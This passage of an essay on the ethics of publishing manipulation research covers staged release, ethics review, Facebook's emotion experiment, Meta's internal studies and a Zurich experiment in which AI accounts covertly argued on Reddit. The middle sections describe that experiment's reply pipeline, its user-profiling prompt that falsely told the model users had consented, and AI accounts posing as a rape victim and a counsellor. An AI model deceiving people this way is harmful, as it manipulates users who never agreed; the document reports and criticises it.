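Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the capabilities for which it sets warning levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the warning level for this capability is exploratory. It concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, possibly causing severe harm. The trial by Akbulut and colleagues is part of the company's effort to measure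 this capability.

A threshold is useful only if developers can reliably test whether a model has crossed it. King writes that the company is still working out how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes conversations, where people may be more susceptible. A developer could not ethically test whether a model is safe for recovering gamblers by having it tempt them to bet. The people most at risk are therefore likely to be missing from the tests developers use to decide whether to release a model.

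### Why staging suits hacking better

The clearest recent cases of staged release concern hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, to use in securing their software, because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but was less sure of its practical advantage in finding them. In June, Anthropic announced a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

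OpenAI has also been most concerned about hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began revising its framework after a model called Astra came close to the highest cybersecurity threshold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's delay was useful because the organisations with early access could find and patch flaws in their own software. A company that restricted a highly manipulative model for two months could give early access to clinics and regulators, but they could not remove the public's vulnerability to manipulation in that time. They could prepare warnings and rules, which work more slowly and less reliably than software patches.

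### What the gambling team could stage

The relapse predictor is the easiest part of the team's work to control. The team could keep it on a server and let each approved clinic submit messages from up to 50 patients a week. That might be plenty for a clinic, but a bookmaker that had obtained access under a false name would need about 38 years to screen 100,000 customers. Patients would have to agree to let the researchers see their messages, and some would refuse.

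Limiting use does not protect a short prompt or the wording that tempts gamblers, because an outsider can reuse either after seeing it once. The team can withhold either of them or show them to a few trusted people, but it has no weaker version to release as a trial. Defenders could learn something about a larger GPT-2 from a small one, but they would learn little about a sentence that tempts many gamblers from one that tempts few.

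The team can't stage the finding itself either. Once it has written that a chatbot can predict a relapse from twenty messages, every reader knows. It could delay the finding or describe it more vaguely, but it can't release half of it and see what people do before releasing the rest. Solaiman and colleagues published a finding of this kind in the same report that explained why OpenAI had held back GPT-2. Kreps and McCain had noticed that people often explained away errors in a fake story if the story seemed plausible, and a propagandist could use this without a language model.

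The team would also struggle to detect misuse between stages. It could search marketing forums, ask gambling helplines to collect suspicious messages, and ask the chatbot's provider to check for requests for similar wording. Like OpenAI's monitoring, this would mostly catch amateurs, because a large bookmaker could use the wording privately in emails to its own customers.

Few victims would report it. Sabour and colleagues' participants rarely noticed that a chatbot was manipulating them, and a man who starts betting again after a friendly message will probably blame himself. In the formula above, *d* would be small, so six months without reports would be almost no evidence that the next stage was safe.

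The team would do better to tie each release to a repair rather than to a lack of complaints. It could publish the finding and the size of the effect first, because regulators and clinics need to know about the problem before they can act. It could share the wording and the data confidentially with a regulator and with an independent team to check the analysis. It could release the prompts once the main chatbots refused them, although the prompts would still work on some openly available models.

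The wording works in any email, so there may never be a complete fix. The team could reconsider every six months whether to publish it. If the regulator found that bookmakers were already using similar messages, the team would have much less reason to withhold the wording.

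## Ethics review and what it leaves out

The gambling team would have needed an ethics review board's permission to test its wording on people, long before deciding whether to publish it. Such a board, called an institutional review board in the United States, can refuse a study or change its design. Boards mostly protect the people who take part in a study, and US boards are told not to consider how the findings might later be used, even if those uses could be dangerous.

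### What a review board weighs

The scandal over the Tuskegee syphilis study did much to shape the American system of ethics review. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied untreated syphilis in hundreds of Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. Doctors did not tell the men what disease they had, and withheld penicillin long after it had become the standard treatment. In 1974, Congress set up a national commission on research ethics, which published the Belmont Report in 1979.

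The Belmont Report sets out three principles. Respect for persons requires that people agree to take part, knowing what the study involves. Beneficence requires researchers to keep risks low and justify the remaining ones by the expected benefits. Justice requires them to choose participants fairly and not concentrate the risks on people who are easy to recruit or unable to refuse.

Ethics review began as a response to medical research, and social science came under it almost by accident. In *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, Schrag compares the social sciences to Rosencrantz and Guildenstern, minor characters in someone else's play. He argues that regulators borrowed a protective measure from medicine without looking into alternatives.

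The *Institutional Review Board Guidebook*, a federal handbook, says that board members should identify a study's risks and make sure the researchers have reduced them as far as possible. They should then decide whether those risks are reasonable given the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge to be gained. They should also check what the researchers will tell volunteers and how they will protect privacy, and decide how often to review the study again. Poor design counts against a study, because a sample too small to support any conclusion would expose people to risk for nothing.

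Much depends on whether a study involves more than "minimal risk", meaning more risk than people meet in daily life or routine examinations. According to the handbook, boards should consider the particular people in the study, since a modest change of diet can be dangerous for someone with diabetes. A board would probably also consider a tempting message risky for a recovering gambler, even though most adults see betting adverts every day. The board might require the team to use play money, keep a counsellor on call and check on the volunteers for months afterwards.

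The board would also have to consider what to tell participants at the end. Researchers who deceive participants usually explain the deception afterwards, which they call debriefing. The handbook warns that debriefing can do harm. A man who learns that a chatbot rated him likely to relapse may find recovery harder.

Ethics reviewers might give the team's relapse predictor much less attention than the wording the team tested in its trial. The Partnership on AI points out that US rules have exemptions for second-hand data, which most machine learning researchers use. If the team trained the predictor on existing chat logs, it might not get full review, even though it could expose many more people than the trial did.

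Privately funded research often falls outside the US rules on ethics review. A company can set up its own board, as Google DeepMind did for the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, but an American bookmaker that tested two messages on its customers would usually need no approval.

### The rule on long-range effects

US ethics boards follow a federal policy known as the Common Rule, published in the online federal regulations (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017). Under section 46.111(a)(2), which covers risks and benefits, a board should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. The quotation is from the Justice Department's version, which has identical wording.

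The handbook gives a hypothetical example much closer to the gambling team's problem, in which memory research helps advertisers develop new ways of encouraging "arguably harmful consumer behaviors". The handbook says a board should not count this among the risks.

The rule treats the benefits and harms of later use unequally. A board must count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit, and much of that importance lies in what people will later do with it. The board can therefore count the gambling study's potential to help clinics prevent relapses, but it has to ignore the study's potential to help bookmakers cause them.

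There are still good reasons for the rule. Board members are mostly local academics, who can judge whether a questionnaire will upset people but can't foresee what strangers will do with the answers in ten years. The handbook's other example, research that links race or gender to intelligence, suggests a second reason. If boards could reject a study because of its possible effect on policy, they could reject it because they disliked its likely conclusion. That would threaten research on police violence or a popular welfare programme as much as research on intelligence.

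A study can therefore be safe for its participants even though its findings endanger other people. Suppose the gambling team recruits 200 volunteers, shows half of them the wording, and finds that it brings ten more of them back to betting than an ordinary message does. The board can keep the harm to those ten people small by requiring play money and a counsellor. If a bookmaker later sends the same wording to 100,000 people who have given up gambling, and it works equally well, 10,000 of them will return with real money, but the board's calculation doesn't include them.

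Wang and Kosinski's study of dating photos had the same gap. The men with the most to lose from a program that detects sexual orientation lived in countries hostile to gay people and had never posted a picture on an American dating site, so they weren't participants.

The rule limits what a review board is responsible for, but a university, funder or journal can still ask about consequences separately. Other countries have their own systems. The Partnership on AI notes that there is no global standard, but finds that boards generally consider only effects on participants.

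### Facebook's experiment on emotions

People often object to a study without saying whether they mean its method or its result. The best-known example is *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds. Some saw fewer of their friends' posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. The researchers counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

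Users who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. The drop in negative words was similar among users who saw fewer negative posts.

Many people were furious when the paper appeared, mainly because nobody had asked the users for permission. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, though few users can have expected that accepting it would enrol them in an experiment on their mood. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The journal published an expression of concern but did not retract the paper.

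The complaint about how Facebook ran the experiment is strong. An average effect of one word in a thousand is weak evidence about what happened to users who were already depressed, and an ethics board would have asked how the researchers planned to look after them. But the finding gave outsiders almost nothing to misuse. Only Facebook could alter the news feed, and it already had the results. Suppressing the paper would mainly have kept users from learning about the experiment.

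### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

The Zurich experiment went further. It took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?*, an anonymous summary by the research team, describes how AI-run accounts joined these discussions from November 2024 to March 2025 without revealing what they were. Each reply went through several steps:

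1. Software picked out new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023.
2. It assigned each post at random to one of three conditions: a generic reply, a reply personalised to the poster, or a reply in the style of the forum.
3. For personalised replies, a language model read up to 100 of the poster's latest posts and comments, and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
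4. Language models drafted 16 replies.
5. Another model compared the drafts in pairs until one was left.
6. An account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes.

A researcher checked each comment for harmful content. For the forum-style replies, the team fine-tuned a model on old comments that had earned deltas.

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the team excluded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. The table shows the share of replies that earned a delta and how it compares with individual human users' success. "Experts" are users who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

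| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Did better than this share of users | Did better than this share of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 0.18 | 0.13–0.25 | 99% | 98% |
| Generic | 0.17 | 0.12–0.23 | 98% | 96% |
| Forum style | 0.09 | 0.05–0.14 | 88% | 75% |
| Human comments | 0.03 | 0.02–0.03 | | |

Personalising the replies made no clear difference, which fits what Hackenburg and colleagues found with a much larger sample. Imitating comments that had worked before seems to have made the replies less persuasive. This is a little surprising, although Hackenburg and colleagues had no success with a similar method either.

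The gap between AI and human comments is large, but the comparison favors the AI. Each AI reply was chosen over 15 other drafts, while the human figure includes hastily written comments. The comparison with experts is fairer, and the AI still did very well. The team had to discard 55% of the posts, which is more worrying. If people who disliked a reply were more likely to delete their post, those who remained would have been easier to persuade. A delta also shows only that someone conceded a point that day.

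The summary omits the accounts' false identities, which may explain part of the experiment's success. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the forum's moderators found accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. If readers were persuaded because they believed they were talking to a survivor, the experiment partly measured the effect of lying about identity.

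### What the committee had approved

According to the Zurich summary, the university's ethics committee approved the study. But in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said a faculty committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The advice was not binding. The researchers went ahead without telling participants, and they broke the forum's ban on AI comments.

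In their prompt for guessing users' traits, which 404 Media reproduces, the researchers also told the model that it need not worry about ethics and that the users had given informed consent, though none had.

The team told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said that the subject was too important not to study, and that the experiment would have been impossible if they had disclosed their use of AI. The moderators replied that they had often helped researchers who asked first, and that OpenAI had tested its models with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on unwitting users.

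A downloaded copy of the forum is a weaker test, because the original poster can't say whether a new argument works. The Zurich team also fairly objected that paid volunteers know they are being watched. But neither point explains why the experiment needed accounts posing as rape victims. A committee with the power to insist could have forbidden invented identities and left the rest of the experiment largely unchanged.

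The university thought the risks, including trauma, were minimal, but Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell worried about harm to the forum, which depends on people believing they are arguing with other people. Review boards are poorly equipped to assess that kind of harm because it falls on a community and not on any one participant.

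### What non-publication achieved

The moderators asked the university to block publication. According to Retraction Watch, the university replied that it had no power to do so, and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to the importance of the study's findings. The university had given the lead researcher a formal warning. Then Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands", and within days the university reported that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish.

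By then the team had circulated its summary. It closed public access to the file, but this did little to keep the method from propagandists. Retraction Watch had kept a copy and linked to that instead, so anyone can still read the success rates and the six steps for producing the replies. The prompt for profiling users is in a news article.

Other researchers have lost more because no full paper was published. A full paper might have shown how the results changed when the team counted the deleted posts, or whether invented identities made replies more successful, since peer reviewers would have asked about both. The public has a startling comparison, 0.18 against 0.03, that nobody outside the team can check properly.

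The decision not to publish still denied the team the usual reward for research, gave the moderators what they had asked for, and may make the next team think harder before deceiving a forum. But these are reasons to punish a wrongful method, and they would apply equally if the AI had persuaded nobody.

### Whether to use the comments

The comments soon became research data. Reddit let the moderators release an archive, and in *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the archive's 1,532 AI comments. They used a language model to label each comment for references to identity, claims to authority and common reasoning errors.

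The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal experience, in 43% of the comments. It appealed to outside sources such as laws or research in 75%, and to personal experience in 65%. It disagreed with or corrected the other person in 93%, but conceded something in 73%. Jaidka and Ahmed cite earlier studies that suggest people arguing on the same forum make far fewer claims to authority, but they did not compare human and AI comments from the same discussions.

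Jaidka and Ahmed's results on reasoning need more caution. About 44% of the comments relied on a vivid case as evidence of how common something is. They describe confirmation bias as especially prevalent, but their table puts it at 24%, behind four other errors. Two people who checked the labels mostly agreed with the model, but their earlier corrections had helped to improve its instructions, so the agreement would probably be lower on new comments.

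The analysis describes how the AI argued but not which tactics won deltas, and the archive doesn't record which model or condition produced a comment. These gaps make the material less useful to a manipulator than the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their predictor, where each reply came with a measure of its effect. Someone patient might still find the deltas in the public discussions and match them to the tactics.

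Jaidka and Ahmed defend their work by arguing that ignoring such episodes does not reduce the risk. Persuasive AI is already in use, and people who write rules for it need to know how it behaves outside a laboratory. Jaidka and Ahmed did not contact or deceive anyone. Refusing to read the comments would not undo what happened to the forum's users, and it would waste the one benefit they might get from the episode.

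The first objection to publishing is that the users never agreed to the experiment and their representatives asked that nobody publish the results. If researchers publish papers based on the data anyway, future teams may expect their own data to be used however they obtain it. The physician Henry Beecher argued in 1966 that journals should refuse improperly obtained medical data even at a real loss to medicine, partly because refusal would discourage the practice.

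Jaidka and Ahmed's study also raises a privacy question. It was exempt from board review because they treated the comments as public text that contains no identifiable information about people. But some of the comments came from a model that had inferred the reader's ethnicity and politics, and each is a reply to a real person's post. A board might well have allowed the study, perhaps on the condition that nobody link the comments back to the users.

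The case for using the comments seems better, because Beecher's argument is about rewarding wrongdoers. Jaidka and Ahmed had no part in the experiment, and their paper brings no credit to the Zurich team, which is still anonymous. Beecher's argument would be much stronger if the Zurich team tried to publish the data themselves a few years later.

### Medicine's duty to publish

Medical ethics mostly favors making results public, so anyone who wants to withhold a result on ethical grounds has to address it. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki is the best-known international code for medical research on people. Its 2024 text requires researchers to make their results public, including negative and inconclusive ones. It also requires them to register a study in a public database before recruiting the first participant.

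The duties to register trials and to publish their results both protect patients. People accept the risks of a trial partly because others will learn from it, and a researcher who withholds the results breaks that bargain. Registration makes results harder to withhold, because anyone can see that a trial took place and ask what it found.

The same paragraph of the Declaration also says that journals should not accept reports of research that broke its principles. Researchers can still make their results public, because the Declaration allows results to be made "otherwise" available instead of published. The Declaration did not apply to the Zurich experiment, which was not medical, but the university could have used the same distinction by releasing a plain report of the methods and results, without a journal's endorsement or publication credit for anyone.

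Gambling disorder is a medical diagnosis, so the gambling team might well come under the Declaration. The team could meet the duty to report by publishing how many people returned to betting because of the wording, what harm they suffered and how the team looked after them. It is less clear whether the team would also have to publish the wording. Under the Declaration, researchers are accountable for the completeness of their reports, and doctors reading about a drug trial would expect to learn which drug was tested. But doctors need the drug's name to prescribe it, and they would have no such use for the wording.

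Registering a study raises the problem of disclosure before publication, because a useful entry has to describe what the researchers will do to people. The description "messages designed to bring former gamblers back to betting", for example, would be public before the team knew whether the messages worked. The team could describe the type of message in the registry and give the review board the exact text, so that someone could later check that the team had not changed it.

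### Asking authors and applicants about consequences

Since review boards leave out the wider consequences of research, other bodies have tried to address them. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. The Partnership on AI reports that authors were confused about what to write. Some thought they should explain how their work would benefit society, some listed only harms, and others wrote about research ethics in general. In 2021, the conference moved the question of broader impact into a checklist that also covers reproducibility and the treatment of participants.

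Recent versions of the checklist also include a question about the safeguards authors have put in place when they release data or models with a high risk of misuse. That question would cover the gambling team's predictor, but it may not cover the team's wording, which is a sentence in the paper itself. Reviewers can refer a worrying paper to ethics reviewers, but most authors have posted a preprint by then, so a conference's request to remove a dangerous passage usually comes too late.

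When an ethics question is compulsory, many authors also answer it only because they have to. *Recognition Without Mitigation* found that, five years after the NeurIPS experiment, it was still rare for researchers publishing on AI hacking to admit that their progress could help attackers.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes place earlier and has more leverage, because researchers who apply to certain grant programmes don't get the money until they have completed it. They must describe their project's risks to society and say what they will do about them, then discuss their answers with a panel from several disciplines. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers after the review's first year, when it worked with a large AI grant programme. All who replied were willing to go through it again, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project.

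The sample was small, so the true share could be from 37% to 77%, and people may speak well of a panel that will review their next grant. But a study's design is still easy to change during grant review. A panel could ask the gambling team to test how well a warning protects people against a tempting message that bookmakers already send, so that the team doesn't have to find a more tempting one.

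### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

In 2021, the Partnership on AI made six recommendations for the whole field:

- researchers should report more in their papers, including what is new, why they did the work, its possible consequences and the computing it took;
- they should make talk about consequences a normal part of research;
- heads of laboratories should review consequences early, while a project can still change;
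- they should praise colleagues who point out risks;
- conferences and journals should judge how seriously authors have discussed consequences;
- a separate group, with a wider range of experts, should decide what to do about papers that pose a serious risk.

Under the Partnership's scheme, one group of reviewers grades a paper's discussion of risks, and a second group looks for ways to publish safely, such as cutting a passage or giving code only to people it has checked. Being frank about risks helps authors with the first group. If the same reviewers also decided whether to accept the paper, honest authors would have a reason to keep quiet, because a team that wrote "a bookmaker could use this tomorrow" might be rejected when "we foresee no misuse" would have been accepted.

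The Partnership also advises authors to write about what their own work adds, and to cite others for the general dangers of the field. This would reduce repetition across papers about dangers such as fake news. The advice is similar to Shevlane and Dafoe's question about what an attacker would have known anyway.

These are proposals, and the Partnership did not measure how many laboratories or conferences adopted them. It warned that reviewers are already overworked, that authors may treat the questions as a formality, and that passing review may create a false sense of security. Even a government board of experts may reverse its position, as the US biosecurity advisory board did when it recommended cutting parts of some research, then changed its mind after the authors revised the manuscript.

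### Journal rules and the charge of censorship

Some journals now consider harm to people who never took part in a study. In 2022, *Nature Human Behaviour* announced in an editorial, *Science must respect the dignity and rights of all humans*, that its editors might ask for changes to a paper, or refuse it, if the harm to a social group outweighed the benefit of publishing. The harms it covered included those from other people's misuse of the results, and US review boards have to leave out almost exactly this kind of harm.

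Critics have called ethics review censorship. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark et al., 2023) argues that scientists who suppress research often sincerely want to protect vulnerable groups, but rarely have evidence about the harm they are preventing or the harm that suppression causes. The paper calls for journals to be open about such decisions so that others can study them.

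The worry behind the US rule also applies to editors, who can mistake an unwelcome conclusion for a dangerous one. The Partnership on AI describes a 2020 open letter against a paper that claimed to predict criminality from faces. Its signatories wanted the publisher, Springer, to drop the paper and all publishers to refuse similar work. Springer said it had rejected the paper. Bad science was reason enough to reject it, but a ban on the whole subject would also have blocked a careful study showing that such programs don't work.

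Rules about dignity also suit exploitable vulnerabilities poorly. An editor might object to a study showing that bookmakers deliberately pursue addicts, because it portrays the addicts as weak, yet accept a respectful paper whose appendix contains the wording that works best on them. Editors would do better to ask what a reader could do with each part of the paper. They could then ask for a dangerous passage to be removed and still publish the conclusion, whatever it was. A public note explaining what they had removed, and why, would address much of Clark and colleagues' complaint.

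### Treating manipulation like an infection

*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the term "social challenge study" for research that deliberately exposes people or communities to a social risk, such as misinformation or covert bots. The idea draws on medical trials in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or a drug. The paper's examples include the Zurich experiment and a University of Minnesota study in which researchers knowingly sent flawed code to the volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system to see whether they would notice.

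Doctors who infect volunteers have to show that no safer method would answer the question. They use the lowest dose that works, watch for complications and keep the infection from spreading. Sen and colleagues want similar standards for social research. Researchers would justify any deception to an independent board, limit how often and how intensely people encounter the harmful material, and consult the community. If they could not ask each person for consent, they would ask the platform or its moderators instead.

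The idea of a dose is useful because even small exposures have effects. Sen and colleagues cite an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan, who found that asking people whether they agreed with conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when the question also offered an alternative explanation. Researchers can therefore sometimes reduce the harm by changing how a question is asked, without giving up the study.

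Under these standards, the Zurich researchers would have had to ask the moderators first, and the moderators would probably have refused. Sen and colleagues accept that the public interest can sometimes justify research without individual consent, but they would still expect the researchers to explain why smaller or simulated studies were not enough.

The gambling study fits the model less well. Doctors choose healthy young volunteers because an infection is least likely to harm them. If the gambling team likewise recruited people who had never placed a bet, it would learn nothing about relapse. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet defined a "healthy" participant in social research, and advise researchers to look at what makes people vulnerable in a particular situation. For the gambling team, that might mean recruiting people who have not bet for several years, have blocked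 their own access to betting sites and have someone to call.

Containing the harm is even harder. Sen and colleagues consider people outside a study, but mainly those whom a participant might affect, for example by repeating a false story to a friend. They also advise researchers to balance openness against harm when they share results, but don't explain how. Doctors can isolate an infected volunteer until the danger has passed. The gambling team can look after its volunteers just as carefully, but if it publishes the wording, other people will be exposed to it without being screened by a board or monitored by a counsellor.

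## Whether withholding protects people or leaves harm unaddressed

Once the gambling team has published its wording, nobody can look after the people who receive it, so secrecy seems the safer choice. But secrecy could also leave people exposed to a weakness that someone is already exploiting. A team that withholds a finding is relying on five assumptions:

1. The finding makes misuse easier.
2. The people likely to misuse it don't already have it.
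3. Silence keeps it from them.
4. The people who could protect those at risk either don't need it or can learn it privately.
5. Whoever withholds it will act on it.

Withholding a finding protects nobody if it wouldn't help anyone cause harm, or if the people who would misuse it already have it or will soon get it anyway. Even when withholding prevents some misuse, it can leave harm unaddressed because the people who could help never learn of the problem, or because those who know about it do nothing.

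### How much work a finding saves

A finding makes misuse easier if it saves someone work that they could not or would not have done. Hackenburg and colleagues' predictor is good evidence that this can happen, since it made a small open model about 50% more persuasive. But many findings save very little work. Sabour and colleagues' list of manipulation tactics gave no measurable advantage over a simpler prompt, and Cambridge Analytica still had to pay for its own data after reading the research.

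Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication saves the most effort for people of middling ability. Without the published result, finding the gambling team's wording might mean testing 200 phrasings, each on 1,000 former gamblers. A bookmaker with 200,000 lapsed customers could do that in a day, but a marketer with a list of 500 people could not.

### What Facebook knew about insecure teenagers

Companies with that much data may learn about a weakness without help from researchers. In 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* obtained a 23-page internal Facebook document. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, the document described how algorithms could work out from posts and contacts when users, some as young as 14, felt "worthless", "anxious" or "a failure". It also described how advertisers could reach them when they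 needed "a confidence boost".

The Next Web's *Facebook accused of targeting vulnerable teens with predatory ads* (2017) reports that two Australian Facebook executives wrote the document. Facebook confirmed that it was real, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017). But the company told RNZ (*Is Facebook selling information about your mood to advertisers?*, 2017) that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state and that the document had not followed its research process.

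The denial and the document can both be true, because a company may be able to do something that it does not sell. The document supports the limited claim that people inside a large platform had noticed the commercial value of detecting a vulnerable moment. It describes what Facebook could do, but doesn't show that any advertiser did it, that the guesses about mood were accurate, or that an insecure teenager is more likely to buy. It also doesn't show that Facebook got there first, and De Choudhury and colleagues had published their work on predicting depression from Twitter posts four years earlier.

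A later document is more informative because a court examined it. In May 2020, researchers at the company, now Meta, made a presentation called "Teen Fundamentals", which drew on neuroscience and nearly 80 of the company's own studies. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes it at length. The presentation described teenagers as "very vulnerable" because emotion, novelty and reward drive their decisions while the part of the brain that sets limits is still developing. It called approval and acceptance "huge rewards" for teenagers on Instagram, and a diagram linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time on the app.

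Anyone could have read about the teenage brain in a textbook, but it is much harder for outsiders to learn which features bring teenagers back to Instagram. Meta had learned this from its own users. If an academic team had made the same discovery, withholding it would have kept it from parents, teachers and small competitors, but not from Meta.

This supports Wang and Kosinski's reason for publishing their warning about faces, at least when the likely misuser is a large company, but it is not evidence that fraudsters know what Meta knows. In the earlier calculation, *q* may be close to one for platforms and close to zero for amateurs, so the team has to decide which group would do more harm.

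### How long silence lasts

Facebook's document on insecure teenagers reached a newspaper the same year it was written. Other research stayed inside the company longer. In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal studies that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. A study that Meta stopped in 2020 became widely known only in November 2025, when court filings described it.

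Even a company with thousands of employees can therefore keep a secret for five years, which is long enough to matter, but the company did not choose when the secret came out. A university team has fewer people who might leak a result, though the ethics board, the funder and former students may know something about it. Other researchers may also make the same discovery, as three groups did with the PHP flaw within two weeks.

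Withheld findings will probably take longer to rediscover when the work requires experiments on people. An AI model can search a program for flaws overnight, but learning which sentence brings gamblers back to betting takes longer because someone has to send the sentences and wait for responses. Withholding should therefore protect people longest when findings depend on rare data or a long trial. However, the organisations that have such data, and customers to experiment on, include some of those most likely to misuse the findings.

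A team that decides to withhold its results should prepare for a leak by writing a warning with a clinic and agreeing who will send it. Patients can then have advice on the day the wording gets out, when they might otherwise first hear about it from a bookmaker.

### When only the regulator knows

Private notice may not provide all the benefits of publication, even if it avoids the danger. Drug companies must give regulators the results of trials that they may never publish, so regulators have long known things that doctors did not.

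*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files with journal articles for 12 antidepressants tested on 12,564 patients. The FDA had files on 74 trials and judged 38 of them positive, or 51%. Journals published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as the FDA had judged them. A doctor who read every published trial would have found 48 apparently positive results out of 51, or 94%.

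Advocates of withholding recommend reporting results in confidence to the responsible authority. The FDA had received the full results this way, but doctors still prescribed from a distorted record. The agency could use the results to decide whether a drug went on sale, but not to help a doctor choose between that drug and another treatment for a particular patient.

The problem has shrunk but has not gone away. In a 2022 update, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues found that companies had transparently published all 15 positive trials of newer antidepressants but only 7 of the 15 negative ones.

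The comparison with manipulation research is imperfect because the missing drug trials mostly had disappointing results, whereas a careful team studying manipulation would withhold its most successful ones. The published record would then make manipulation look less effective than it is. Suppose ten teams test whether chatbots can bring people back to gambling. Four find an effect of 20 percentage points and withhold the result because it is dangerous, while six find an effect of 2 points and publish. The true average is 9.2 points, but the published average is 2, and readers would conclude that chatbots are nearly harmless. Legislators who rely on the published studies would have little reason to act.

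### What Meta found and what it did

The last assumption, that whoever withholds a finding will act on it, is hardest to defend when acting would cost the company money. A 2019 slide among the documents Haugen copied said that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that this referred only to girls who already had such issues. It added that, on 11 of the 12 problems studied, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

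That reply corrected a misunderstanding, since one in three girls with a problem is far fewer than one in three of all girls. The research also relied on what teenagers thought had caused their feelings, which they might not know. But Meta could have answered these questions two years earlier by publishing the study with those explanations.

In 2020, Meta used a stronger method in Project Mercury, working with the survey firm Nielsen to study what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. The filings, from a lawsuit by American school districts, say Meta then called off further work and did not publish the result.

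Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave a different explanation, reproduced in Legal Reader. He said the study was a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome "expectation effects", and that the company stopped it because they could not. People who give up Facebook for a week know they have done so, whereas patients in a blinded drug trial don't know whether they are taking the real pill. Participants who have heard that Facebook is bad for them may therefore expect to feel better and report that they do.

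The possibility that media coverage influenced the results is a serious objection to the finding, but a weaker reason for not publishing it. Meta could have released the pilot with a warning about this. It could also have asked people in advance how they expected to feel, then checked whether those who expected no change also improved. According to Fast Company, the filing shows that some employees rejected the media coverage explanation.

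The school districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, according to a Reuters report quoted in Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*. Project Mercury's reported result concerned people who gave up Facebook, not teenage girls in particular, so it does not flatly contradict that statement, but Congress would still have wanted to know about the study.

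None of this secrecy was for safety, since a fraudster can't use the finding that people feel better after a week away from Facebook. The case therefore offers little evidence about an academic team that withholds a dangerous method and has nothing to gain from doing so. It is much stronger evidence against letting a company decide alone whether to tell the public about a weakness that its own product may exploit.

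### What courts have decided since

The lawsuits moved quickly in 2026. The table lists the main outcomes, mostly from Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

| When | Who sued | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March | A young woman in Los Angeles | Jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million |
| March | New Mexico | Jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law, with $375 million in penalties |
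| May | The first school district chosen for a federal test trial | Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap all settled |
| August | New Mexico, second phase | Judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment |
| August | Nearly every US state and territory | Meta settled for up to $18 billion and promised changes for teenagers |
| October | Two teenagers in Los Angeles | Meta settled with both |

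In October, a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty over privacy and hate speech, not this research. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta is appealing the Los Angeles verdict after the trial judge refused to overturn it.

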